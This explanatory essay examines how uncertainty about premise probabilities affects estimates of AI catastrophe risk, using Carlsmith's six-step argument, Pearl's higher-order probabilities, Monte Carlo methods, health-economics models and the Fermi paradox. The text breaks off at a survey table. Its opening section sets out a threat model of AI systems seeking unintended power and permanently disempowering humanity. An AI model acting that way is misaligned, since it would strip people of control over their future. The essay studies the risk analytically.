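# Why probability mass near zero need not lower the expected probability of AI catastrophe

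## Premises, probabilities and uncertainty about probabilities

Researchers have no past cases from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Many instead list the steps that would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the probabilities. Each step is a premise, and the product is an estimate of the probability that all the premises are true. Nobody knows the probability of any premise with much precision, and people who use the method disagree about how that uncertainty affects the final estimate.

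### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) worries that certain AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have, and that humanity will permanently lose control. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and have reasonably accurate models of what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, still treats Carlsmith's version of the argument as a leading one, although he thinks its defenders have not made their case.

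The table gives the premises with Thorstad's short labels and Carlsmith's original probabilities, all for the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
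| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

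where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. For six premises the rule becomes

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₆ | A₁ and … and A₅).

The rule holds whether or not the premises influence one another, provided that every probability after the first is conditional on the premises before it. If two premises each have a probability of 50%, and the second is true exactly when the first is, then the probability that both are true is 50%. Multiplying the two unconditional probabilities would wrongly give 25%. Carlsmith thought that damaging power-seeking is a lot more likely if the incentives are strong and alignment is hard, and his 65% for the fourth premise already includes that increase. Thorstad drops the conditions, which suits his purpose of examining the premises separately but would not suit multiplying their probabilities.

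Splitting the argument into premises makes it easier to see where people disagree. Thorstad's criticism concerns Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. Both are supported by instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue it. He argues that existing defences of this idea do not show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. A reader who was persuaded to halve both probabilities and keep the others unchanged would arrive at about 1.3%.

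The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also listed ways the format can mislead. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine having really accepted the earlier premises. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything, which lowers the product further with each added premise. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think the check proved much, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

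Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. His low and high values for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall figure to more than 10%, but he left the report's probabilities for the six premises unchanged. In a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys the future of the human species in double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline or breakdown into premises, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

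### What a distribution over a probability can represent

A credence, such as Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty, is the single probability that a person assigns to an event, all things considered. A distribution over risk assigns weights to possible values of a probability, and what it describes is less obvious. Pearl (2013) points out in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that once an event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero. Observing the outcome therefore cannot show that the event's probability beforehand was really 40%.

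A spread of probabilities can represent ignorance about which world is the actual one. For reasons nobody yet understands, aligning advanced AI may turn out to be easy, in which case humanity lives in a low-risk world, or hard, in which case the risk is high. Pearl compares two coins, one from the street and one that a dishonest gambler made in his basement. Suppose the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded towards heads (60% chance of heads) and a 10% chance of being loaded towards tails (40% chance of heads). The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, yet most people feel surer of that figure for the street coin. Pearl attributes this to contingencies, which are unknown facts that would change the estimate if they came to light. The gambler's coin has several that are fairly likely to be true, while the street coin has almost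 none.

The value attached to each world can be the credence that a well-informed person would hold after learning that it is the actual world, so catastrophe need not have an objective chance, as a coin toss might. In another of Pearl's examples, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player faces suspension, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a bonus. Across the eight combinations, the probability of a win ranges from 40% to 70% and averages 53%. Learning that the star will play and that the field will probably be wet raises the average to about 56% and narrows the spread.

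The shape of the spread depends on how finely one divides the worlds. Pearl, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, warns that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread around the same probability. To limit this freedom, he counts causes of the event as contingencies and excludes its consequences. But the causes can still be described in more or less detail. If the description included all of physics, almost every prediction would be certain, so almost all the conditional probabilities would be 0 or 1. If the risk of catastrophe were 5%, worlds with a probability of 0 would then have 95% of the weight and worlds with a probability of 1 would have the other 5%. The expected probability would still be 5%, even with nearly all the weight at zero.

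A spread can also describe how far an estimate would move with more evidence or more thought. Lewis (2020) calls this the resilience of an estimate in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*. He advises a forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 to report that number rather than "roughly 0.4", and to add how much it would be likely to change, for instance by a factor of two after an hour's thought. Carlsmith makes a similar translation in a footnote. It is puzzling to have a 50% credence that one's own credence is above 90%, so he reads this as a 50% credence that six months of thinking would raise it above 90%.

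On this reading, the spread must average to the present credence, because a person who expected further thought to lower the estimate on average would have reason to lower it now. Suppose that an hour's thought will either halve the forecaster's 0.37 to 0.185 or double it to 0.74. For the average to be 0.37, halving must have a probability of two-thirds and doubling a probability of one-third, since equal probabilities would give an average of about 0.46. The forecaster will therefore probably end up with a lower number, even though 0.37 is the right one to give today.

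Disagreement between people also produces a spread. If one expert says 2% and another says 30%, the two answers form a distribution, though each expert may be sure of their own figure. A 2022 essay that put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1.6% built its distribution from survey answers. The best way to pool such answers is partly an empirical question about which methods forecast well. Treating each answer as a possible world with its own level of risk requires a further assumption, roughly that one respondent is right and nobody knows which.

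### Do probabilities of probabilities collapse?

A standard objection to all this is that a probability of a probability is only an intermediate step in a calculation. Suppose that someone gives 40% to the claim that a president has a 70% chance of re-election, and 60% to the claim that the chance is 45%. Then that person's probability of re-election is

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55.

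The two levels have collapsed into one number, 55%, and someone who has to bet on the election needs nothing else.

Pearl agrees that an agent who thinks nature first draws a coin from an urn of variously biased coins, and then tosses it, will bet on a single toss exactly as if there were one coin with the average bias. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) gives the mathematical reason. The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a higher-order probability is a conditional expectation of that quantity. Averaging the conditional expectations gives back the original probability. According to *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), if there is only one kind of probability, it must be the one that people use to compute expectations and make decisions. The two levels then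 fit into a single joint distribution, although combining them may lose information.

The reply to the objection rests on that last qualification. The levels do carry information, provided that one says what they range over. Compare an even split between a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 99% risk with an even split between 27% and 73%. Both average to 50%. But learning which world is actual would make someone almost certain of the outcome in the first case, and would leave them quite uncertain in the second. If the speaker cannot say what distinguishes the worlds, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart, and the objection has more force.

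Pearl has a coin example in which the information makes a practical difference. A defective machine produces double-headed coins 49% of the time, double-tailed coins 49% of the time, and fair coins otherwise. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. If two tosses then give a tail and a head, the coin must be fair. The probability is still 50%, but no further fact about the coin's manufacture would now change it. Bets on two heads in a row also differ, because the probability is 25% for a fair coin but 49.5% for an untested coin from the machine. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives the wrong answer for the untested coin because both tosses depend on which kind of coin it is.

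The reply gives reasons to use distributions and to be careful about when to reduce them to a single number, but no reason to report anything other than 55% for the president's re-election. Most of the disagreement about AI risk is about which single number a distribution supports.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 4% or 40%, and that each value has a weight of one-third. The mean, or expected probability, is the average of the values weighted by how likely each is:

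(1% + 4% + 40%) / 3 = 15%.

This is the same operation as the collapse in the election example. If 300 planets were in humanity's position, with 100 each at 1%, 4% and 40% risk, we would expect catastrophes on 1 + 4 + 40 = 45 of them, or 15%.

The median, the value with half of the weight on either side, is 4% here. Raising the highest value does not change it. If the highest value were 90% instead of 40%, the median would still be 4%, but the mean would rise to almost 32%.

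The geometric mean of odds is calculated from the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three values become odds of 1/99, 1/24 and 2/3. One averages the logarithms of the odds and converts back, which for three equally weighted values means taking the cube root of their product. This gives odds of about 1 to 15.3, or a probability of about 6.1%. Some people defend this average as a way to pool the opinions of different forecasters. If the three values describe three kinds of planet, however, the expected number of catastrophes is still 45 in 300.

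These distinctions matter when an analyst carries uncertainty through the chain rule, usually by Monte Carlo propagation. The analyst puts a distribution on each premise's probability, draws a value at random from each, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of the product. Carlsmith tried a rough version, which somewhat narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, and noted that it missed certain correlations. In such simulations, most of the resulting distribution often lies near zero, well below the product of the single best estimates. Some have inferred that the probability of catastrophe is therefore lower than that product.

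## Why the mean of the product equals the product of the means

If two conditions hold, the average of the simulated products equals the product of the best estimates, however much of the distribution lies near zero. Each best estimate must be the mean of the distribution for its premise, and the uncertainties must be independent, so that learning the true probability of one premise would give us no information about another's.

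### From two premises to many

Suppose an argument has two premises. The first has a probability of either 10% or 50%, with equal weight on each, so its mean is 30%. The second, given the first, has a probability of either 20% (with a weight of three-quarters) or 80% (with a weight of one-quarter), so its mean is 35%. The product of the means is 10.5%.

If the uncertainties are independent, the second premise has a 3/4 chance of being at 20% whatever the value of the first. The combination of 10% and 20% therefore has a weight of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The table gives the risk and weight for all four combinations.

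| | Second premise at 20% | Second premise at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First premise at 10% | risk 2%, weight 3/8 | risk 8%, weight 1/8 |
| First premise at 50% | risk 10%, weight 3/8 | risk 40%, weight 1/8 |

The mean risk is

The mean of the product is 3/8 × 2% + 1/8 × 8% + 3/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 40% = 0.75% + 1% + 3.75% + 5% = 10.5%.

Although seven-eighths of the weight is on risks of 10% or less, the mean is still exactly 30% × 35%, or 10.5%.

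Averaging one row at a time shows why. In the top row, the first premise has a probability of 10% and the second averages 35%, so the risk averages 10% × 35% = 3.5%. In the bottom row, the first premise has a probability of 50%, so the risk averages 50% × 35% = 17.5%. The rows are equally likely, so the overall average is 10.5%. This works because the premises are independent, which means the second averages 35% in both rows.

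The general proof has the same structure. Let X be the probability of the first premise, with possible values x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights p₁, p₂ and so on. Let Y be the probability of the second premise given the first, with values y₁, y₂, … and weights q₁, q₂, …. Under independence, the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has weight pᵢqⱼ. Writing E for the mean,

E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼxᵢyⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ (Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ) = (Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ) = E[X]E[Y].

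The bracketed sum after the second equals sign is the mean of Y. It is the same for every i, so it can come outside the sum over i. For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums.

To add a third premise, treat XY as a single quantity and apply the result again. Repeating this for n premises gives

E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ].

Each new premise must be independent of all the earlier ones taken together, and independence between every pair is not enough. Suppose three premises each have an equal chance of being at 10% or 90%. The first two are independent, and the third is at 90% exactly when the first two match. Any one value gives no information about another, but any two determine the third. The mean of the product is then 18.9%, whereas the product of the means is 12.5%.

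### Independent uncertainties, dependent events

The proof does not require the premises to be independent events. Consider a space probe that has to survive its launch and then land safely. Landing depends on the launch, because a probe that explodes at launch will never land. Suppose the engineers think the rocket is equally likely to be 10% or 90% reliable, and think the same of the parachute, given a successful launch. If learning the rocket's reliability would not change their estimate of the parachute's, the uncertainties are independent, and the chance of a safe landing is 50% × 50% = 25%.

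The chain rule already accounts for the dependence between the events, because the parachute's reliability is conditional on a successful launch, just as Carlsmith's later premises are conditional on his earlier ones.

Events can also be independent while the uncertainties about their probabilities are correlated. Two tosses of a coin from Pearl's defective machine are independent once we know the kind of coin, but until then they share an unknown chance of heads. The premises about AI could be similar, and correlated uncertainties of that kind do change the mean of the product.

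### What a simulation calculates

Written out for an argument with n premises, Monte Carlo propagation goes as follows.

1. Choose a distribution for each premise's probability. Call the means m₁, m₂, …, mₙ.
2. Draw one value from each distribution, independently of the other draws.
3. Multiply the n values to get one simulated risk.
4. Repeat the drawing and multiplying N times, and record the results as R₁, R₂, …, R_N.
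5. Calculate the average and the median of the results, and plot how often each level of risk occurred.

According to the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution converges on the mean of that distribution. Each simulated risk is a draw from the distribution of the product, whose mean is m₁m₂…mₙ by the identity above. Therefore, as N grows,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N → m₁m₂…mₙ.

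An analyst who wants only the expected probability doesn't need a simulation, because multiplying the means gives the exact value that the simulation would slowly converge to. A simulation also gives the rest of the distribution, including the median and the chance that the risk exceeds some level. If the average of a very long run differs from the analyst's product, the draws were correlated, the numbers multiplied were not the means, or the code has an error.

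### Four premises at 10% or 90%

Suppose that an argument has four premises, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others. This gives 16 equally likely combinations. As in the example of the planets in humanity's position, it helps to imagine 160,000 such arguments, 10,000 for each combination. The table groups them by how many of the four premises are at 90%.

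| Premises at 90% | Risk of catastrophe | Planets | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |
| One | 0.09% | 40,000 | 36 |
| Two | 0.81% | 60,000 | 486 |
| Three | 7.29% | 40,000 | 2,916 |
| Four | 65.61% | 10,000 | 6,561 |
| All planets | | 160,000 | 10,000 |

We would expect 10,000 catastrophes on 160,000 planets, so the mean risk is 6.25%. If every premise had a probability of exactly 50% on every planet, each planet would have a risk of 0.5⁴ = 6.25%, and we would again expect 10,000 catastrophes.

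The median risk is 0.81%, and 110,000 of the planets, or 11/16, have a risk below 1%. But those planets account for only 523 of the expected catastrophes, while the other 50,000 account for 9,477, or about 95%. Somebody on a randomly chosen planet could truthfully say both "we probably live in a low-risk world" and "the probability of catastrophe here is 6.25%", because the first statement is about which kind of planet it is and the second is about what will happen on it.

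The simulation can also include the outcome. For each of the four premises, it draws 10% or 90% with equal probability, then tosses a coin with that chance of landing heads. It records a catastrophe if all four coins land heads. Over many runs, each coin lands heads half the time, and because the draws are independent, the result for one premise doesn't change the chance of heads for the others. The results are therefore indistinguishable from those of four fair coins, and all four land heads in an average of one run out of 16, or 6.25%.

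A simulation with few runs can give a misleading average because so much of the mean comes from the rare case where all four premises come out at 90%. Ten runs have a 52% chance of missing this case, and their average will then typically be about 2.3%. When the case does turn up, the average is too high. These errors balance out in the long run, so the method has no bias, but more than half of such small simulations would underestimate the risk.

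The uncertainty can range from zero to the maximum without changing the mean. The next table keeps each of the four premises at a mean of 50% and widens the gap between its two possible values.

| Probability of each premise | Mean risk | Median risk | Weight below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 6.25% | 6.25% | none |
| 45% or 55% | 6.25% | 6.13% | none |
| 30% or 70% | 6.25% | 4.41% | 1/16 |
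| 10% or 90% | 6.25% | 0.81% | 11/16 |
| 0% or 100% | 6.25% | 0% | 15/16 |

In the last row, catastrophe is certain in one world out of 16 and impossible in the other 15, so the mean is still one in 16, or 6.25%. The same holds for continuous distributions. If each of the four probabilities were uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%, the mean would again be 6.25%, while the median would be about 2.5% and about 32% of the weight would lie below 1%.

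Adding premises widens the gap between the mean and the median. With an even number of premises at 10% or 90%, the median product has as many high values as low ones. Two more premises therefore multiply the median by 10% × 90% = 9%, but they multiply the mean by 50% × 50% = 25%. Going from four premises to six lowers the median from 0.81% to 0.07% and the mean from 6.25% to 1.56%, so the mean goes from about eight times the median to about 21 times. With six premises, about 89% of the weight lies below 1%, and the other 11% supplies about 89% of the mean.

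The mean falls because the argument gets longer without any of the conditional probabilities rising. Uncertainty does not cause the fall, since six premises each known to have a conditional probability of exactly 50% would also give 1.56%. Uncertainty does explain why the median is so much lower than the mean.

### Low draws and high draws

Low draws outweigh high ones within a single run of the simulation, but this does not lower the expected risk. If two premises come out at 10% and 90%, their product is 9%, compared with 25% if both were at 50%. Compared with 50%, a draw of 10% divides the product by five, while a draw of 90% multiplies it by only 1.8, and even a draw of 100% would only double it. Once one premise has come out at 10%, the product cannot exceed 10%, and with four premises, 15 runs out of 16 contain at least one such draw.

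If two premises are each independently assigned 10% or 90% with equal probability, the four combinations are equally likely and their products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The first three are below 25%, the product of the means, by 24, 16 and 16 percentage points, or 56 in total. The fourth is above 25% by 56 points. The runs in which both draws are high exactly offset the others because a mean depends on differences in percentage points, not on ratios.

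The same balance holds for one premise at a time. If three of the four premises stay at 50%, lowering the last from 50% to 10% reduces the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%, and raising it to 90% increases the risk to 11.25%, a change of five percentage points either way. If the other three had a product of c, the change would be 0.4c in either direction. An analyst can therefore replace the uncertain premise by its mean without altering the expected risk, then do the same for each remaining premise. This requires c to have the same average whether the last premise is high or low, which independence ensures.

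The distribution is skewed because a product of many uncertain factors is roughly symmetric in ratios, not in percentage points. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend to have a roughly symmetric, bell-shaped distribution. In the four-premise example, a risk nine times the median of 0.81% is exactly as likely as a risk one-ninth of it. But the higher risk is 7.29%, which is 6.48 points above the median, while the lower is 0.09%, only 0.72 points below. A risk 81 times the median is also as likely as one 1/81 of it, and these are 64.8 points above and 0.8 points below. The average of all these differences, weighted by probability, is 5.44 points, and adding it to the median gives the mean of 6.25%.

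Someone who thinks more carefully about a premise may decide to give more weight to very low values but not to very high ones. This lowers the mean for that premise, and with it the expected risk. But the single best estimate for the premise should fall by the same amount, so the simple product will still match the simulation.

### The variance of a product

Uncertainty about the premises does affect the variance of the risk, which measures how widely the risk is spread around its mean. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The square of a product is the product of the squares, and if the premises' probabilities are independent then so are their squares. The identity for means can therefore be used a second time. If premise i has mean mᵢ and variance σᵢ², then the mean of its square is σᵢ² + mᵢ², and

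Var(X₁X₂…Xₙ) = (σ₁² + m₁²)(σ₂² + m₂²)…(σₙ² + mₙ²) − m₁²m₂²…mₙ².

A premise at 10% or 90% is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.5, so it has σ² = 0.16 and m² = 0.25. For four such premises the variance of the risk is

0.41⁴ − 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.0283 − 0.0039 = 0.0244.

The standard deviation of the product is about 15.6 percentage points, or two and a half times the mean of 6.25%. With six premises it is about 6.7 points, more than four times the mean in that case. If all the premises were certain, every σᵢ and the variance would be zero. The formula for the mean does not contain σᵢ.

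The standard deviation also determines how many runs a simulation needs for a given precision, because the typical error in the average of N runs is the standard deviation divided by the square root of N. In the four-premise example, where the true value is 6.25%, 5,000 runs would give a typical error of about 0.22 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 24,000 runs.

All this describes the spread of the risk, which is different from uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen. If the outcome is coded as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none, and the expected probability is m, the variance of the outcome is m(1 − m), which is about 0.0586 when m is 6.25%. The variance is the same whether the four premises are each known to have a probability of 50% or could each be at 10% or 90%. In the second case, 0.0244 of the variance, or roughly 42%, comes from not knowing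 the premises' true probabilities, and learning them would remove that part on average. In the first case, that part is zero because the probabilities are already known.

### A lower bound from the dangerous worlds

Anyone who has given some weight to dangerous worlds can find a minimum for the expected probability without knowing the rest of the distribution. Let R be the risk and let a be any level of risk. Then

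E[R] ≥ a × P(R ≥ a).

Suppose the risk is lowered to exactly a in every world where it is at least a, and to zero in every other world. No world's risk has risen, so the new mean cannot be higher than the original. The new mean is a multiplied by the total probability of the worlds where the risk was at least a, so the original mean is at least that large. This result is a rearrangement of Markov's inequality.

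If someone gives 10% weight to worlds in which the risk of catastrophe is at least 40%, their expected probability of catastrophe must be at least 4%, even if the risk is zero in all the other worlds. If they also say that their credence in catastrophe is 1%, they are being inconsistent. To fix this, they would have to lower the weight of the dangerous worlds, lower the risk in them, or raise the 1%. The bound does not depend on independence or on how the person arrived at the distribution.

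In the four-premise example, 1/16 of the weight is at 65.61%, so the mean is at least 4.1%, five times the median. Another 4/16 of the weight is at 7.29%, which adds 1.8 points and raises the lower bound on the mean to about 5.9%.

The weight near zero restricts the mean much less. Suppose we know only that 11/16 of the weight lies below a risk of 1%. If that weight is all at zero and the remaining 5/16 is at 1%, the mean is about 0.3%. If that weight is just below 1% and the rest is at 100%, the mean is almost 32%. So "the risk is probably below 1%" is compatible with expected probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

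The mean must be at least half the median, because at least half of the weight lies at or above the median. The median sets no similar upper limit on the mean, which can be many times larger. In the case where every premise is at 0% or 100%, the median is zero.

### The parallel in health economics

Health economists face the same problem when estimating whether a treatment is worth its cost. Their models combine uncertain inputs, such as the probability of death and the cost of a hospital stay, into a net benefit, which is the money value of the health gained minus the extra cost. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* (Thom, 2022) describes a deterministic analysis as evaluating the model with every input at its mean. A probabilistic analysis evaluates it over the inputs' distributions, usually by repeated random draws, as in Monte Carlo propagation.

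The two kinds of analysis give the same mean if the model is multilinear and the inputs it multiplies together are independent. Multilinear means that the output is a linear function of each input when the others are fixed. Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014) use this result in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* to avoid running one simulation inside another when they calculate the value of learning some of the inputs. If a term in the net benefit is a product of mutually independent inputs, its expected value is the product of their expected values, so the analyst can insert the means directly. An argument that multiplies the probabilities of its premises is a model with one such term.

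A multilinear model can contain some correlated inputs and still allow the shortcut. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information* (2019) has an artificial model with three treatment options and 12 uncertain inputs. One term multiplies the probability of side effects by the probability of avoiding a critical medical event and the value of that outcome. The correlations are between inputs for different treatments, such as the costs of the second and third, and the model does not multiply these together, so the expected values can still go straight into the formula.

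An input needs more care when the analyst has described it on another scale, such as log-odds, because converting the mean from that scale may not give the mean probability. Madan and colleagues apply their methods to a model of fluid treatment for African children with severe malaria. They put a symmetric distribution on the log-odds of death without the treatment, which gives a probability with a median of 25% and a 95% interval from 15% to 40%. Their approximation formula puts the mean probability at about 25.5%, slightly above the 25% obtained by converting the mean log-odds. In an argument about AI, too, the number to multiply for each premise is the mean of its probability.

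The gap between the two analyses can be larger in Markov models, which simulate a group of patients moving between states, such as healthy and dead, over successive periods. These models often use the same uncertain probability in every period and so multiply it by itself. If the chance of surviving one period is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the chance of surviving two is either 1% or 81%, which averages 41%. Using the mean of 50% for both periods would give 25%.

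Thom's real example is an evaluation of rivaroxaban, a drug for coronary or peripheral artery disease. An extra year of life in full health cost £16,602 in the deterministic analysis and £8,138 in the probabilistic one. Thom also compared two invented treatments in 10,000 scenarios, using a model with only three states. The two analyses gave different answers about which treatment was cost-effective in roughly 2% to 7% of scenarios, depending on which treatment was favoured in the probabilistic analysis. In one scenario, the deterministic cost was £23,536 and the probabilistic cost was £19,661, on opposite sides of the £20,000 threshold.

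Thom recommends probabilistic analysis for all non-linear models, including moderately complex decision trees. A chain of premises is also a decision tree, but a very simple one in which each uncertain probability appears only once. If those probabilities are independent, probabilistic and deterministic analyses give the same mean.

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, makes a similar distinction in the 2026 version of its manual. It prefers cost-effectiveness estimates from probabilistic analyses "when possible unless the model is linear". It also asks analysts to run enough simulations to keep random error small, and to examine the evidence on correlation between inputs and include it in the analysis.

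## The 2022 calculation that reported 1.6%, and the Fermi paradox method behind it

The 2022 essay that put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1.6% took its method from a paper about extraterrestrial life. Allowing for uncertainty correctly makes an enormous difference to the answer in that paper. But the paper is about whether a whole galaxy is empty, and uncertainty affects that question differently from whether one catastrophe will happen.

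### An empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that we should expect many civilisations even if the chance of intelligent life around each one is modest. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the fact that nobody has found a sign of any.

Discussions of the paradox often start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors. These are the number of stars formed each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect, and the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

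Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the habit of giving each uncertain factor a single value. In their invented example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The mean of each factor is 0.1, so the product of the means is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilisations on average.

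If every star had exactly a one-in-a-billion chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. Using single values had understated the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the factors are independent. Drawing the factors at random changes only how the civilisations are spread over the possible galaxies. Half of the draws imply fewer than about nine civilisations, and about a quarter imply fewer than one. About 2% imply more than 1,000, and these account for almost 40% of the mean.

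In the paper, N is the expected number of civilisations given the true value of every factor, so it can be less than one. The actual number can differ from N by chance, and the probability that it is zero is about e⁻ᴺ. A galaxy with N = 1 therefore has a 37% chance of being empty, and one with N = 0.5 has a 61% chance.

Sandberg and colleagues then collected dozens of published calculations, whose values for N ran from 0.0003 to 100 million. To represent the research community's uncertainty, they made synthetic estimates by picking one of the published values at random for each factor and multiplying the picks. They also ran a second version with distributions based on their own reading of the science. Most of the uncertainty in that version concerns how often life begins, for which their distribution has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

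| | Synthetic estimates from the literature | The authors' own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% | 38% |

They use the third row to approximate the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and the last row for the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The result does not depend much on the smaller uncertainties. With every factor except the origin of life set to the most optimistic published value, the chance that N is below 1 is still 41%. So we should not be surprised to see no other civilisations, even though the mean number is in the tens of millions.

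### A count of civilisations and a probability of catastrophe

Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that a count is zero. For that they had to average e⁻ᴺ over all the possible values of N:

P(empty galaxy) = E[e⁻ᴺ].

The chance that the galaxy is empty can be far larger than e raised to the power of minus the mean of N, because e⁻ᴺ does not fall in a straight line as N rises. Raising N from 100 to 199 hardly changes the chance, since a galaxy with N = 100 is already almost certain to contain someone. Lowering N from 100 to 1 raises the chance of emptiness from almost zero to about 37%. The overall chance therefore depends on the whole distribution of N, especially its lower end.

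In an argument about AI, the product of the premises is not a count. It is already the probability of the event in question, so with R for the risk,

P(catastrophe) = E[R].

The expected probability of catastrophe is linear in the risk in each possible world, so raising the risk by five percentage points in one world exactly offsets lowering it by five points in another world with the same weight.

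In the invented galaxy, the counterpart to this second formula is the probability that a particular star has intelligent life, which is one in a billion with or without the uncertainty. The uncertainty matters for the whole galaxy because all the stars share the same unknown factors. If those factors make life very unlikely to begin, they do so at every star, and the whole galaxy is likely to be empty. Two tosses of a coin from Pearl's defective machine are linked in the same way.

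Suppose the earlier argument, with four premises at 10% or 90%, applies to 100 planets, and the true values are the same on all of them. The expected number of catastrophes is 6.25, just as it would be if every premise were known to be at 50%. In that case, the chance that all 100 planets escape would be 0.9375¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. With the shared uncertainty, it rises to about 46%, because the risk may be low on every planet. But the chance that any particular planet escapes is 93.75% in both cases, which is what matters for humanity, with its one planet.

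In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the essay that reported the 1.6% figure, Bates (2022) explains the Fermi result with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean number of civilisations is 5 billion, but an empty sky should not be puzzling, because the coin may have landed tails.

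This is correct, and the probability of an empty sky is 50%. That 50% is the mean of a 0% chance of emptiness after heads and a 100% chance after tails. Averaging the probabilities gives the right answer, even though the mean number of civilisations is a bad guide to whether there are any. If God's coin had instead decided whether the risk of AI catastrophe was 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe would be their mean, 18%.

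In Bates's own example, the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that made trousers for 1.97 legs would not sell any. This too is the mean of a count, and no customer has that number of legs.

### The survey

Bates has a background in health economics, where analysts routinely run probabilistic models. He wrote the essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, invited challenges to its views on AI. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. The fund had estimated a 15% probability of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities. According to Bates, the fund had said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

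Bates first looked for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave a probability for each. The eleven he found were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, all with the same six steps. The fund's question also differed from Carlsmith's. It assumed that AGI exists, had no 2070 deadline, and concerned only AI that escapes human control, not AI that people deliberately misuse. Bates therefore adapted the steps and ran his own survey among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who described themselves as at least marginally expert.

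| Question, each conditional on the ones above | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
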